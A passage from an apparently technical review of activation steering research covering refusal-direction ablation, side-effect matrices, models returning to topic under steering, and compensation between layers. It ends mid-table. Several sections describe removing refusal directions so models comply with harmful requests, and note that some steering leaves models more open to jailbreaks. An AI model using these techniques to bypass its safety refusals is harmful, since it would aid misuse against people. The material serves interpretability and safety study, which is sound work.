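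In Gemma 2 9B, ablation made half of the answers degenerate into repetition. Dang and Ngo attribute this to the size of the change in the logits. If the change varies more across tokens than the original logits do, the same few tokens score highest at every step. The ratio of the change's spread to the original logits' spread averaged 1.03 on harmful prompts in Gemma. No other combination of model and direction exceeded 0.90, and repetition was rare in all of them. Because only one model had a ratio above 1, the exact threshold for repetition is uncertain.

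### Centring the direction

Centred ablation removes the common part from the direction before projecting it out:

r_c = (r − (r·m)m) / ‖r − (r·m)m‖

Harmless prompts then have an average cosine of about zero with r_c, so zero becomes a reasonable reference point for them. The new direction keeps √(1 − overlap²) of the distance between the two groups' means, which is about 90% in Llama 3.2 3B.

In that model, centring raised the average cosine on harmful prompts from 0.32 to 0.58. Only about 0.06 of the increase comes from restoring the 10% of r's length lost to the common direction, which Dang and Ngo partly blame for the weak effect of ordinary ablation. The other 0.20 comes from removing the common part's negative contribution to the cosine, so the misplaced zero seems to have been the main problem.

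| Model | Measure | Ordinary ablation | Centred ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Refusal phrase near the start, harmful requests | 86% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal phrase near the start, harmful requests | 47% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Degenerate answers, harmful requests | 50% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmless answers that changed substantially | 44% | 26% |

In the four models with an overlap above 0.3, centring preserved 12 to 40 percentage points more of the harmless answers. In the other four, the difference was at most 5 points. The rank correlation between the overlap and this benefit was 0.98, although the sample was only eight models. Before generating any text with five of the models, Dang and Ngo also predicted which kind of improvement each would show, and they were right about four.

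Resetting the projection to the harmless mean, as Marshall and colleagues do, also corrects the reference point. But it keeps the original r, so the intervention still depends on how inputs differ along the common direction. When Dang and Ngo tried this correction at the last layer, the share of harmless answers that changed was 39 to 46 points higher than with centring in the three models with the largest overlap. The correction also affected compliance with harmful requests more than centring did in some models, so centring isn't better on every measure.

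Centring also made it possible to strengthen refusal further. Amplification reverses the sign of ablation, so it increases the existing component along the refusal direction instead of removing it. At a strength where amplification without centring made at least 95% of Gemma 2 9B's outputs degenerate, centred amplification still produced fluent text. However, strengthening refusal also increased refusals of harmless requests.

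### Removing an opening or a behaviour

Although centring prevented the repetition in Gemma 2 9B, it barely changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. Its answers no longer opened with refusal phrases, but 116 of 240 instead explained why the request was harmful. Dang and Ngo found a separate direction that distinguished these answers from compliant ones, but ablating it didn't stop the model from deflecting. The model could therefore avoid complying even without the direction for opening refusal phrases.

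The choice of safety classifier could have hidden this. On the same 120 degenerate answers from ordinary ablation, one classifier labelled 1.7% harmful and another labelled 98.3% harmful. According to the second classifier, ordinary ablation made Gemma comply far more often than centred ablation did. The difference disappeared when the researchers counted degenerate answers as failures.

Ablation was much less effective for emotions, which are expressed throughout a text rather than depending on a few opening words. Dang and Ngo tested it on happiness, sadness, anger and fear in stories. Even at three times the normal strength, centred ablation removed 60% of the words for an emotion but lowered a judge's detection of that emotion by only 19 points. It also substantially changed more than half of the answers to unrelated harmless prompts.

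They conclude that removing a single direction at the last layer can control only behaviours determined at a few tokens. An emotion direction may still be necessary earlier in the model. By the last layer, it may already have affected what happens in the story, so that ablating it there can change only the wording.

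## Off-target changes, from social-bias features to a matrix of 67 behaviours

Ablating an emotion direction also changed many answers to unrelated prompts, but researchers find such off-target changes only in the behaviours they measure. Early tests covered a few bias scores, while the largest recent one measures each steering vector's effect on 67 behaviours.

### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

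Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) followed the company's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with a quantitative test of 29 sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. Researchers steered the model with each feature at strengths from −20 to 20 and gave it multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU), biomedical research (PubMedQA), social stereotypes (BBQ), abortion and immigration.

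Steering between about −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy in the two knowledge tests, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. The range was roughly the same for all 29 features, which the researchers hadn't expected. They estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question, so they could have missed small losses inside the range.

One feature is labelled "gender bias awareness" only because it is active on text that discusses gender bias. Increasing its strength from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, where higher scores mean more bias.

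Durmus (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, gives sample text for this feature. The model had to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At strength 5, it wrote one ending with "she" and added a comment about women's historical dominance of nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about women in elementary teaching. Positive steering seems to make the model dwell on gender, which a bias test could easily count as bias. The samples include no negative strengths, so only the scores show the effect of subtracting the feature. The 10% and 13% cover the whole range from −5 to 5, so they don't separate that effect from the effect of adding it.

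Political features also affected answers outside their own subject. Over the same range, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed that share by only 3.9 points.

Anthropic reports no random-direction control, so equally strong steering in any direction might also change the bias scores. However, two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories, and a general disturbance can't easily explain both increases and decreases in bias.

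Prompting produced similar off-target changes. The model gave anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51% of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion. Some off-target change therefore comes from the model's existing associations between political views, which any method of giving it a view on abortion would probably trigger. The effects of prompting were also somewhat unpredictable, as telling the model that it strongly supported abortion rights produced 41% anti-immigration answers, compared with 16% for general support.

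### How to build a matrix of side effects

Anthropic tested 29 features, out of millions, on five evaluations. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects more systematically in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its 67 behaviours include empathy, giving examples, seeking clarification, making minimal changes to code and refusing borderline requests.

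For each behaviour, they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one calling for the behaviour and the other suppressing it. The steering vector is the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token of the prompt, rescaled to length 1. They multiplied it by α and by the typical length of an activation at one middle layer, then added it to every token's activation at that layer.

Ong and colleagues first checked that each vector changed its target behaviour, because a vector that doesn't is little help in studying the side effects of steering that works. A vector passed if it moved that behaviour's score significantly in the intended direction on at least one set of prompts and significantly in the wrong direction on none. This test is fairly lenient, since a vector could pass by working on one set of prompts and having no effect on the others. In the three models, 52, 52 and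 47 vectors passed. Behaviours whose vectors failed stayed in the study as possible side effects.

They then calibrated each vector's strength by looking for the widest range of α in which no sampled text became too repetitive or had a perplexity, measured by the unsteered model, more than 20% above normal. They therefore applied more disruptive vectors more weakly, so the results compare vectors at usable strengths rather than equal ones.

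A test can detect a change in a behaviour only if its prompts give that behaviour a chance to appear. Testing a model only on requests for poems, for example, won't show whether it has become worse at debugging. Ong and colleagues used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems, questions about a supplied document, messages from upset users, creative writing, and borderline requests that could show whether the model refuses too much or too little.

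The entry M(i,j) of the matrix estimates how much steering with the vector for behaviour i changes behaviour j:

1. Add vector i at five evenly spaced strengths across its range and generate four answers at each strength, which gives 20 answers per prompt.
2. Have a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, rate behaviour j in each answer, usually from 1 to 4. The score is the average rating under the judge's own probabilities, so it can lie between whole numbers.
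3. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores and take its slope, as in Tan and colleagues' steerability measure.
4. Average the slopes over the 96 prompts to get M(i,j).

Multiplying M(i,j) by the width of the range gives the total change in score from the most negative strength to the most positive. The whole matrix took about 128,000 generated answers per model.

A slope captures only the odd part of an effect, which reverses with the sign of α. In this made-up example, the strengths run from −2 to 2:

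| Scores for behaviour j | α = −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | M(i,j) | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise with α | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Fall in both directions | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The vector in the lower row does damage at both ends of the range, but its entry is zero. Ong and colleagues tested for curvature and found that it was real but small. However, they tested only entries with a significant slope, so their test would also miss the lower row.

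### Common side effects with a shared pattern

Between 33% and 50% of the off-diagonal entries were significant, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, and the largest exceeded one point. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92.

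In a small control experiment, steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. The side effects therefore depend on the chosen directions.

Most of the scores come from one judge model. A second judge from another model family scored a subset, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the main judge's scores, the correlation with those scores reached the preset threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

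A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. It runs from short, punchy answers to behaviours that require saying more, such as taking initiative and giving examples. Without steering, the strongest pattern in the same 67 scores explains only 9 to 10% of the variation, so steering makes behaviours change together that vary much more independently in ordinary answers. However, about half of the significant side effects remain mostly intact after the main pattern is removed.

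### Side effects that reverse with the roles

Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In the matrix, the first effect is a positive M(i,j) and the second is a negative M(j,i).

Of the pairs of behaviours with significant effects on each other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). Nearly all of these reversals, including all 39 in Gemma 3 4B, held up when Ong and colleagues tested both directions more strictly.

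Many researchers check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between steering vectors. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for the effect of v_i on behaviour j and the effect of v_j on behaviour i. When these effects have opposite signs, at least one of the predictions must be wrong.

A made-up example shows how a reversal can arise. Suppose the activation has two coordinates, one for detail and one for caution. The readout in the table makes the later layers produce the behaviour.

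| Behaviour | Steering vector | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Uncertainty disclosure | (−0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |

Steering towards thoroughness raises uncertainty disclosure by 0.5, perhaps because thorough answers mention caveats. Steering towards uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.5, perhaps because an unsure model writes less. Each side effect is the inner product of the steering vector with the other behaviour's readout. The cosine between the two steering vectors is zero, so someone who checked only the cosine would expect no side effects.

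In Ong and colleagues' tests, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in the side effects of behaviours left out of the fit. The best adjusted version reached 23%, but the best version differed between models.

Asymmetry only partly explains why cosine similarity predicts the signs poorly. Even if the two signs differ in 26% of pairs, a symmetric measure gets one of them right in each of those pairs, so it could in principle predict 87% of all the signs correctly. Cosine similarity does worse than that, presumably because the overlap between two steering vectors is a poor guide to what the later layers do with either of them.

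### Forecasting from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. For the affected behaviour j, they train a linear probe r_j to predict the judge's score from activations a few layers after the steered one. They also fit a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steered layer. Both use only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. The forecast is

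M̂(i,j) = (W v_i) · r_j

which takes the steering vector, estimates its effect on the later layer and reads off the change in behaviour j. Swapping i and j generally gives a different number, so the forecast can predict opposite signs.

The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for vectors left out of the matrix. It covers only behaviours that the probes detect well.

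| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine similarity, adjusted (whitened) | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar vector's measured effects | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast ranks side effects more accurately than cosine similarity does, but it is still far from the best accuracy that measurement noise allows. When steering results for similar vectors are already available, copying those results works better than using the forecast.

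The evidence that the forecast predicts signs better than cosine similarity is weak. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got 68 to 78% of the signs right, while always guessing the more common sign got 50 to 58% right. Raw cosine similarity got 66 to 75% right on its own largest predictions. In a matched comparison, the forecast's advantage was 1.4, 2.3 and 4.1 percentage points in the three models, and none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the forecast has the practical advantage of covering behaviours that have no working steering vector.

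The forecast is also a poor guide to which side effects will be largest. Some behaviours, such as initiative, respond to almost any vector, so a behaviour's average response to other vectors better predicts the size of its side effect. A researcher who can check only five behaviours will find more of the large side effects by choosing those with the highest average response than by following the forecast.

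### General ability and the comparison with prompting

Because M(i,j) is a slope, it can miss general damage, which often occurs whether one adds or subtracts the vector. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a test suite that measures such damage directly. They compared 23 methods in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, mostly on the kind of concepts used in AxBench, with eleven measures of side effects:

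| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Language | Fluency |
| Instructions | Relevance to the instruction; obeying rules that a program can check (IFEval) |
| Ability | General knowledge (MMLU); language understanding (SuperGLUE); mathematics (MATH) |
| Truth and bias | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA); bias when the text leaves the answer open, and when it settles the answer (both from BBQ) |
| Safety | Unsafe answers to harmful requests; refusals of harmless requests (both from JailbreakBench) |

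The overall side effect is the average loss across the eleven measures, relative to the unsteered model and as a fraction of the width of each measure's scale. A value of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the scale.

No steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also causing a larger overall side effect. The strongest competitor, A-PSR, learns vectors that imitate the effect of a prompt and adjusts their strength to each activation. In the 9B model, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an overall side effect of 0.12. The result barely depended on how much weight each measure received. It held for over 99.8% of random weightings drawn uniformly from all possible ones. When a few measures dominated the average, it held for 89% of weightings in the 2B model and 92% in the 9B model.

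Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but with larger off-target changes. The choice of measures may also favour prompting. Five of the eleven come from multiple-choice tests, where the model has little opportunity to follow an instruction to mention casinos, while a steering vector still changes its activations. This is a real advantage of prompting for someone who wants casino terms in essays and correct answers in exams, but it could shrink in a comparison based on free text alone.

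Side effects also grew when the language of the prompts changed. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English prompts and then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are some of the results for the 2B model:

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
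| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The difference-of-means vector promoted the concept equally well in both tests, but the loss of relevance it caused more than doubled. An experimenter who measured only the target concept would have concluded that the vector transferred perfectly.

At low positive strengths, some steering methods slightly raised the 2B model's accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of general ability. When Yang and colleagues reversed the sign, these gains disappeared or became losses. They conclude that the gains depend on the particular direction, because if any weak disturbance helped, either sign should help about equally. The test covers one benchmark and one model, so it doesn't establish how common such gains are.

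This pattern would appear if, for example, steering changed accuracy by α − α² percentage points. Accuracy would rise by 0.25 points at α = 0.5 and fall by 0.75 points at α = −0.5. It would fall by 2 points at α = 2 and by 6 points at α = −2, so strong steering would lower accuracy with either sign. The cross-entropy theorem rules out gains like the one at α = 0.5 only under the assumption that the unsteered predictions are already perfect.

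### Effects on safety behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on 17 datasets about safety and reasoning. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to invent fewer facts, to show less bias or to comply with harmful requests, and measured everything else. Their summary of the side effects, which they call entanglement, is the typical size of the changes:

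entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Squaring prevents gains on one dataset from cancelling losses on another. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2%. The largest effects were on social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and on moral and political judgements. A researcher who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed most of the side effects.

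The direction of a side effect often depended on the model. Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. The direction also depended on the method: two methods both reduced unsupported claims in Llama, but one also reduced contradictions of the supplied text while the other increased them. A test of one vector in one model is therefore weak evidence about the side effects of steering for the same goal with a different method or model.

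By default, Siu and colleagues rejected settings that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement more than doubled in many cases. Steering only on inputs that resemble the target behaviour reversed much of this increase, except for bias. The bias questions were probably too similar to the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, so the method switched steering on too often.

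Steering for an unrelated purpose can weaken a model's refusals. A low cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction doesn't rule this out, since Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusal.

Steering can also have side effects that appear only with certain inputs. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The models kept their general abilities and passed the obvious safety check, refusing plainly harmful requests. But they became substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal.

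### Where the spill-over comes from

One source of off-target changes is overlap between directions. If v and u are directions of length 1 with cosine c, adding αv moves the activation by αc along u, which affects any later component that depends on the activation along u. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, but directions for related concepts can overlap far more. The refusal directions, for example, have typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Removing the overlap may not be enough, since Ong and colleagues cite earlier work in which making steering vectors perpendicular did not eliminate the interference between them.

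The training pairs can also differ in something besides the concept, and averaging keeps any difference that recurs across them. Under AxBench's instructions for writing training answers, which Yang and colleagues reuse, the answer with the concept should include it even if the result isn't fully coherent, while the answer without it should respond naturally. A difference-of-means vector built from these pairs may therefore promote incoherence along with the concept, and more pairs wouldn't help. One could test this by having the answers without the concept include a different one, with the same tolerance for incoherence.

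The dominant pattern in Ong and colleagues' matrices may have a similar origin. Many of the 67 behaviours require saying more, so prompts that call for them probably also call for longer answers. The vectors that contributed most to the pattern were also those that changed answer length most, with a rank correlation of at least 0.93. Correcting the scores for length didn't remove the pattern, so the judge wasn't simply giving longer answers higher scores.

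Some side effects can occur even when the vector isn't flawed. For example, any method that makes answers minimal will remove examples from them. Such conflicts between behaviours don't appear to be the main source of side effects. If they were, pairs of behaviours that rarely occur together in ordinary answers should account for an unusually large share of the side effects, but they accounted for 12 to 17%, almost exactly their share of all pairs.

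Later layers are another source, because they process the changed activation rather than the vector alone. Adding W, which estimates part of this processing, to the forecast improved the correlation in all three models. A further experiment suggests that steered activations also differ from ordinary ones in ways that make probes less accurate. Ong and colleagues ran the steering, recorded the actual change at the later layer and applied their usual probes to it. The correlation with the measured side effects was only 0.33 to 0.45. After they refitted the probes to steered runs, it rose to 0.65 to 0.70 for vectors left out of the fit. The later activations therefore contained much of the information about side effects, but probes trained on ordinary text did not recover it well.

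Comparing side effects at positive and negative α could help tell these sources apart. Overlap and mixed training pairs should produce side effects that mostly reverse when α changes sign, at least at low strengths. Damage from activations far outside their normal range is more likely to appear at both signs. Ong and colleagues already have scores at five strengths for every vector and behaviour, so they could make this comparison without generating new text.

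## A model that returns to its task while being steered

The effect of a steering vector can change partway through an answer, even when an experimenter adds the same vector at every token. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) report that a steered model sometimes drifts off topic, then breaks off and returns to the question. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

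In their main example, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it with a sparse autoencoder feature for body positions. The answer began with standing, sitting and lying. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, with the steering still on. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends. McKenzie and colleagues see this reference as a remnant of the steering. It may come from general disturbance rather than from the body-position concept, since the law has no obvious connection with body positions.

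### Features, strengths and attempts

The experiment used 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet. For each question, McKenzie and colleagues excluded the 100 features most active in ordinary answers to it. Where features had labels, they also dropped the more abstract half, because drift towards an abstract concept is harder to recognise. They then picked features at random from the rest, so the steering pushed towards something irrelevant and usually concrete.

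They set the strength separately for each feature by searching for the value at which first attempts scored 30 on average. Few individual answers scored near 30, because most either stayed largely on topic or went completely off it.

The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, was given the question, the answer and the feature's label. It counted a new attempt only where the model explicitly began again, for example with "Let me try again", and scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the feature's topic. A correction counted as successful if the last attempt scored higher than the first. For 90 to 96% of answers, four other judge models agreed with each other and with Claude about whether the answer contained more than one attempt.

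### How often the model corrects itself

Llama 70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and corrected itself successfully in 3.8%, or about 185 answers. The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, made more than one attempt in at most 1.2% of answers and succeeded in fewer than 1%. Without steering, no model made more than one attempt in any of 7,892 answers, but those answers were good from the beginning and needed no correction.

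The difference between models may not be due to size. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 70B at layer 33 of 80 and Llama 8B at layer 19 of 32, which left about 47 layers after the steered layer in the 70B model and 13 in the 8B model. They chose layer 33 partly because it gave clearer examples of the behaviour, and they say this could bias the results.

About half of Llama 70B's restarts improved the score. This alone is weak evidence that restarting helps, because the second of two random draws from the same distribution would also score higher about half the time.

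Several changes affected how often the model restarted:

- **Prompting.** An instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised the share of answers with several attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%, and successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. The success rate per restart stayed at about half.
- **Training.** McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama 8B on synthetic answers that go off topic and then recover, computing the training loss only on the recovery. More of this data led to more restarts, but no larger share of them succeeded.
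- **Strength.** Restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated strength. With only about 226 answers at each strength, the peak of 2.7% represents about six answers, so its exact position is uncertain.

The type of steering vector made little difference. The model successfully corrected itself in 3.6% of 278 answers when steered with vectors built from activations on random Wikipedia articles, so the behaviour isn't specific to sparse autoencoder features.

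### Features that take part in restarts

To look for features involved in the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues paired each question with its own unsteered answer and then with an answer to a different question. They found 26 candidate features that responded differently to the two kinds of pair. They then steered Llama 70B again while holding all 26 at zero.

| Llama 3.3 70B, steered | More than one attempt | Successful correction |
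|---|---|---|
| No features removed | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 candidate features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed (three sets) | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The random features matched the candidates in how often and how strongly they were active. The drop from 3.8% to 2.8% is unlikely to be due to chance, given nearly 5,000 answers in each of the first two rows. The candidates therefore seem to contribute, although nearly three quarters of the successful corrections remained.

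Eight of the 26 candidates were more active on matching answers than on mismatched ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a detector of off-topic text. On 20 new questions, removing these eight reduced successful corrections about as much as removing the other 18 did. The paper's text reports reductions of 30 to 45% on these questions, but in its table, removing all 26 lowers the rate only from 5.0% to 3.8%, a 24% reduction. With about 240 answers per condition, that is a drop from twelve corrections to nine, which could easily be chance.

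During the off-topic part of corrected answers, the 26 features were 4.4 times as active as in answers that were right from the start. This doesn't show that they lead to the correction, because they could be equally active in off-topic answers that the model never corrects. Comparing the two kinds of off-topic answer would show whether they are.

### What the off-topic text explains

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, presented the restarts as evidence of dedicated internal circuits for checking consistency. The July revision adds two controls and no longer makes that claim.

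In one control, McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered answers, supplied them to Llama 70B as the start of its own answer, and let it continue without steering. Depending on the length of the opening, the model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. Under steering, the same model restarted in only 2 to 3% of answers to the same questions, and only about half of those restarts helped. (The 2 to 3% may be too low for a fair comparison, because the need for long off-topic openings excluded questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early.)

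Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model does not need to detect the steering vector. The vector seems to make the correction worse.

The other control concerns why the answer stays on topic after the restart, even though the vector is still pushing it away. The model may be continuing the most recent text, which is now on topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 corrected answers by giving the steered model an on-topic opening the same length as the text after the correction.

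| Text scored, all under steering | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic opening | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after a correction | 54.5 |

The opening raised the score by 21.8 points, about half as much as the model's own corrected text, which scored 45.8 points above the first row. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the recovery. They leave open whether the rest comes from the wording of the correction or an internal mechanism.

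Selection could explain part of the remainder. The paper counts a correction as steering resistance only if the later attempt scored higher. If all 447 cases met that definition, the text in the last row was selected partly for scoring well, while the continuations in the middle row were not. Generating several new continuations from just after each restart would remove this advantage.

### Compensation between layers

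Earlier research found a different kind of recovery, in which later layers make up for a missing component before the model produces its first token. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, and measured the logit of the token the model had originally ranked first.

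The direct effect of this replacement is the change in the logit if all later layers keep their original outputs. The total effect is the change if those layers respond to the altered residual stream. The total effect was usually smaller, even though the later layers lose information they normally use. In the middle of the network, later layers offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

Part of the restoration came from another attention layer that contributed more than before, and part came from late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top token's logit and now lowered it less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, illustrate the second mechanism with a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. If the later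 component responded to an added steering vector in the same way, it would cancel 70% of the vector's effect on the logit.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text, in several model families. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the later components overcompensated, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

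Some of this repair needs no special mechanism, because removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream. The final normalisation then scales up everything that remains, including other contributions to the correct token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough.

Layers can also oppose each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the two contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly cancelled what the previous one had added. When the researchers scaled up one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

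Whether a layer opposes a change depends on the change's direction. Patrawala and colleagues approximated a layer's response to a small change Δ as λΔ, which leaves (1 + λ)Δ in the residual stream. Among the main directions of the previous layer's output, many had λ near −1, so the next layer removed almost all of the change. Another group had λ around 0.5, so the change grew by about half. They suggest this may be why steering often needs very large strengths, but they scaled the layers' own outputs and did not test steering vectors. The vectors for word tasks in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* stayed effective across most of the network, so the next layer can't have cancelled them completely.

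### The next token and the whole answer

Compensation between layers happens within one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token, so it already affects the next-token logits. A restart takes many forward passes because the model must write the off-topic text before correcting it. Llama 70B could therefore shift a lot in its first few tokens and still finish on topic.

Effects can also build up over an answer. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, who study which tokens to steer, assume that the activation's alignment with the concept, s, changes from one token to the next according to

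s_{t+1} = φ·s_t + (1 − φ)·s₀ + g·m_t + noise

Here s₀ is the unsteered level, φ (between 0 and 1) is the share of any deviation that carries over to the next token, g is the effect of steering one token, and m_t is 1 if the experimenter steers token t and 0 if not. Steering every token eventually raises the average alignment by g/(1 − φ). With g = 0.2 and φ = 0.8, that is a rise of 1, five times the effect of steering one token. Once steering stops, a fifth of the remaining deviation disappears with each token.

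This equation is an assumption that makes their method easier to analyse. It can describe small effects that accumulate, but not the body-positions answer, because in the equation the average alignment under constant steering rises to a plateau and stays there. Explaining a return to the topic during steering requires something else, such as the model responding to the text already written.

A weak final effect therefore doesn't show that the direction did nothing. Suppose a vector directly raises a logit by 2 and later layers cancel 70% of that increase. The remaining 0.6 multiplies the token's odds by 1.8 instead of 7.4, even though the vector caused a large response inside the model. In the body-positions example, someone who scored only the last attempt would record 75 points, about 15 below a typical unsteered answer, and miss that the first attempt was entirely about the wrong subject.

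Explicit corrections are too rare to explain most weak steering results. Even in Llama 70B, more than 96% of steered answers contained no successful correction. Corrections also can't explain why Gemma's wagers hardly changed in Walsh and Barkett's experiment, since a two-number reply leaves no room for a restart. Compensation between layers could have contributed to that result, and perhaps also to the return of a concept under negative steering, but neither experiment tested for it.

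Models may also return to the topic without saying so, and nobody knows how often. McKenzie and colleagues tried using a judge to detect gradual recovery, but a human rater gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to answers the judge had rated 8 or higher. Some of those answers had never gone off topic.

To find where a steering effect disappears, an experimenter could measure the next-token logits twice, once normally and once with the later layers held at their unsteered outputs, and then score successive parts of the full answer. If the logits change a lot only when the later layers are held fixed, that would point to compensation between layers. If the logits and the opening sentences change but the ending doesn't, the model recovered during generation. A small change with the later layers held fixed is harder to interpret, because some directions affect the output mainly through those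 layers.

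## What a steering effect shows about cause

If later layers cancel most of a steering vector's effect, a direction that matters to the model can look unimportant. The opposite mistake is possible too, because a large effect can come from a direction that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. The statement that a direction causes a behaviour can mean four things, each of which needs a different experiment:

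| Claim | Supporting experiment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One can read the concept from the direction | Score new texts along the direction and compute the AUC | Whether the output depends on it |
| Adding the direction is sufficient to change the output | Steer inputs that lack the concept | Whether ordinary inputs ever change the output this way |
| The direction is necessary | Remove it on inputs that have the concept, or reset it to its usual level without the concept | Whether the removal broke something else |
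| The model uses the direction on ordinary inputs | Change it by an amount that occurs naturally, and check that later steps respond as they would to a real change in the concept | Whether the same holds for other inputs |

The refusal experiments showed that sufficiency and necessity do not always occur together. A direction that the model normally uses for a behaviour may also be unnecessary for it, because a backup component can take over and preserve the behaviour when an experimenter removes the direction.

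### Directions that read well and steer badly

Llama 3.1 8B usually follows the user when the user's instruction contradicts the developer's system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model's activations predict which instruction it will follow. The best linear classifier using activations at the last token of the prompt was 97% accurate, averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how the prompts presented them reached 80%, so the activations added 17 points.

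They then steered the model towards the system prompt on four conflicts, such as JSON against plain text. Compliance is the share of answers that followed the system prompt, not counting broken text:

| Direction added | Compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
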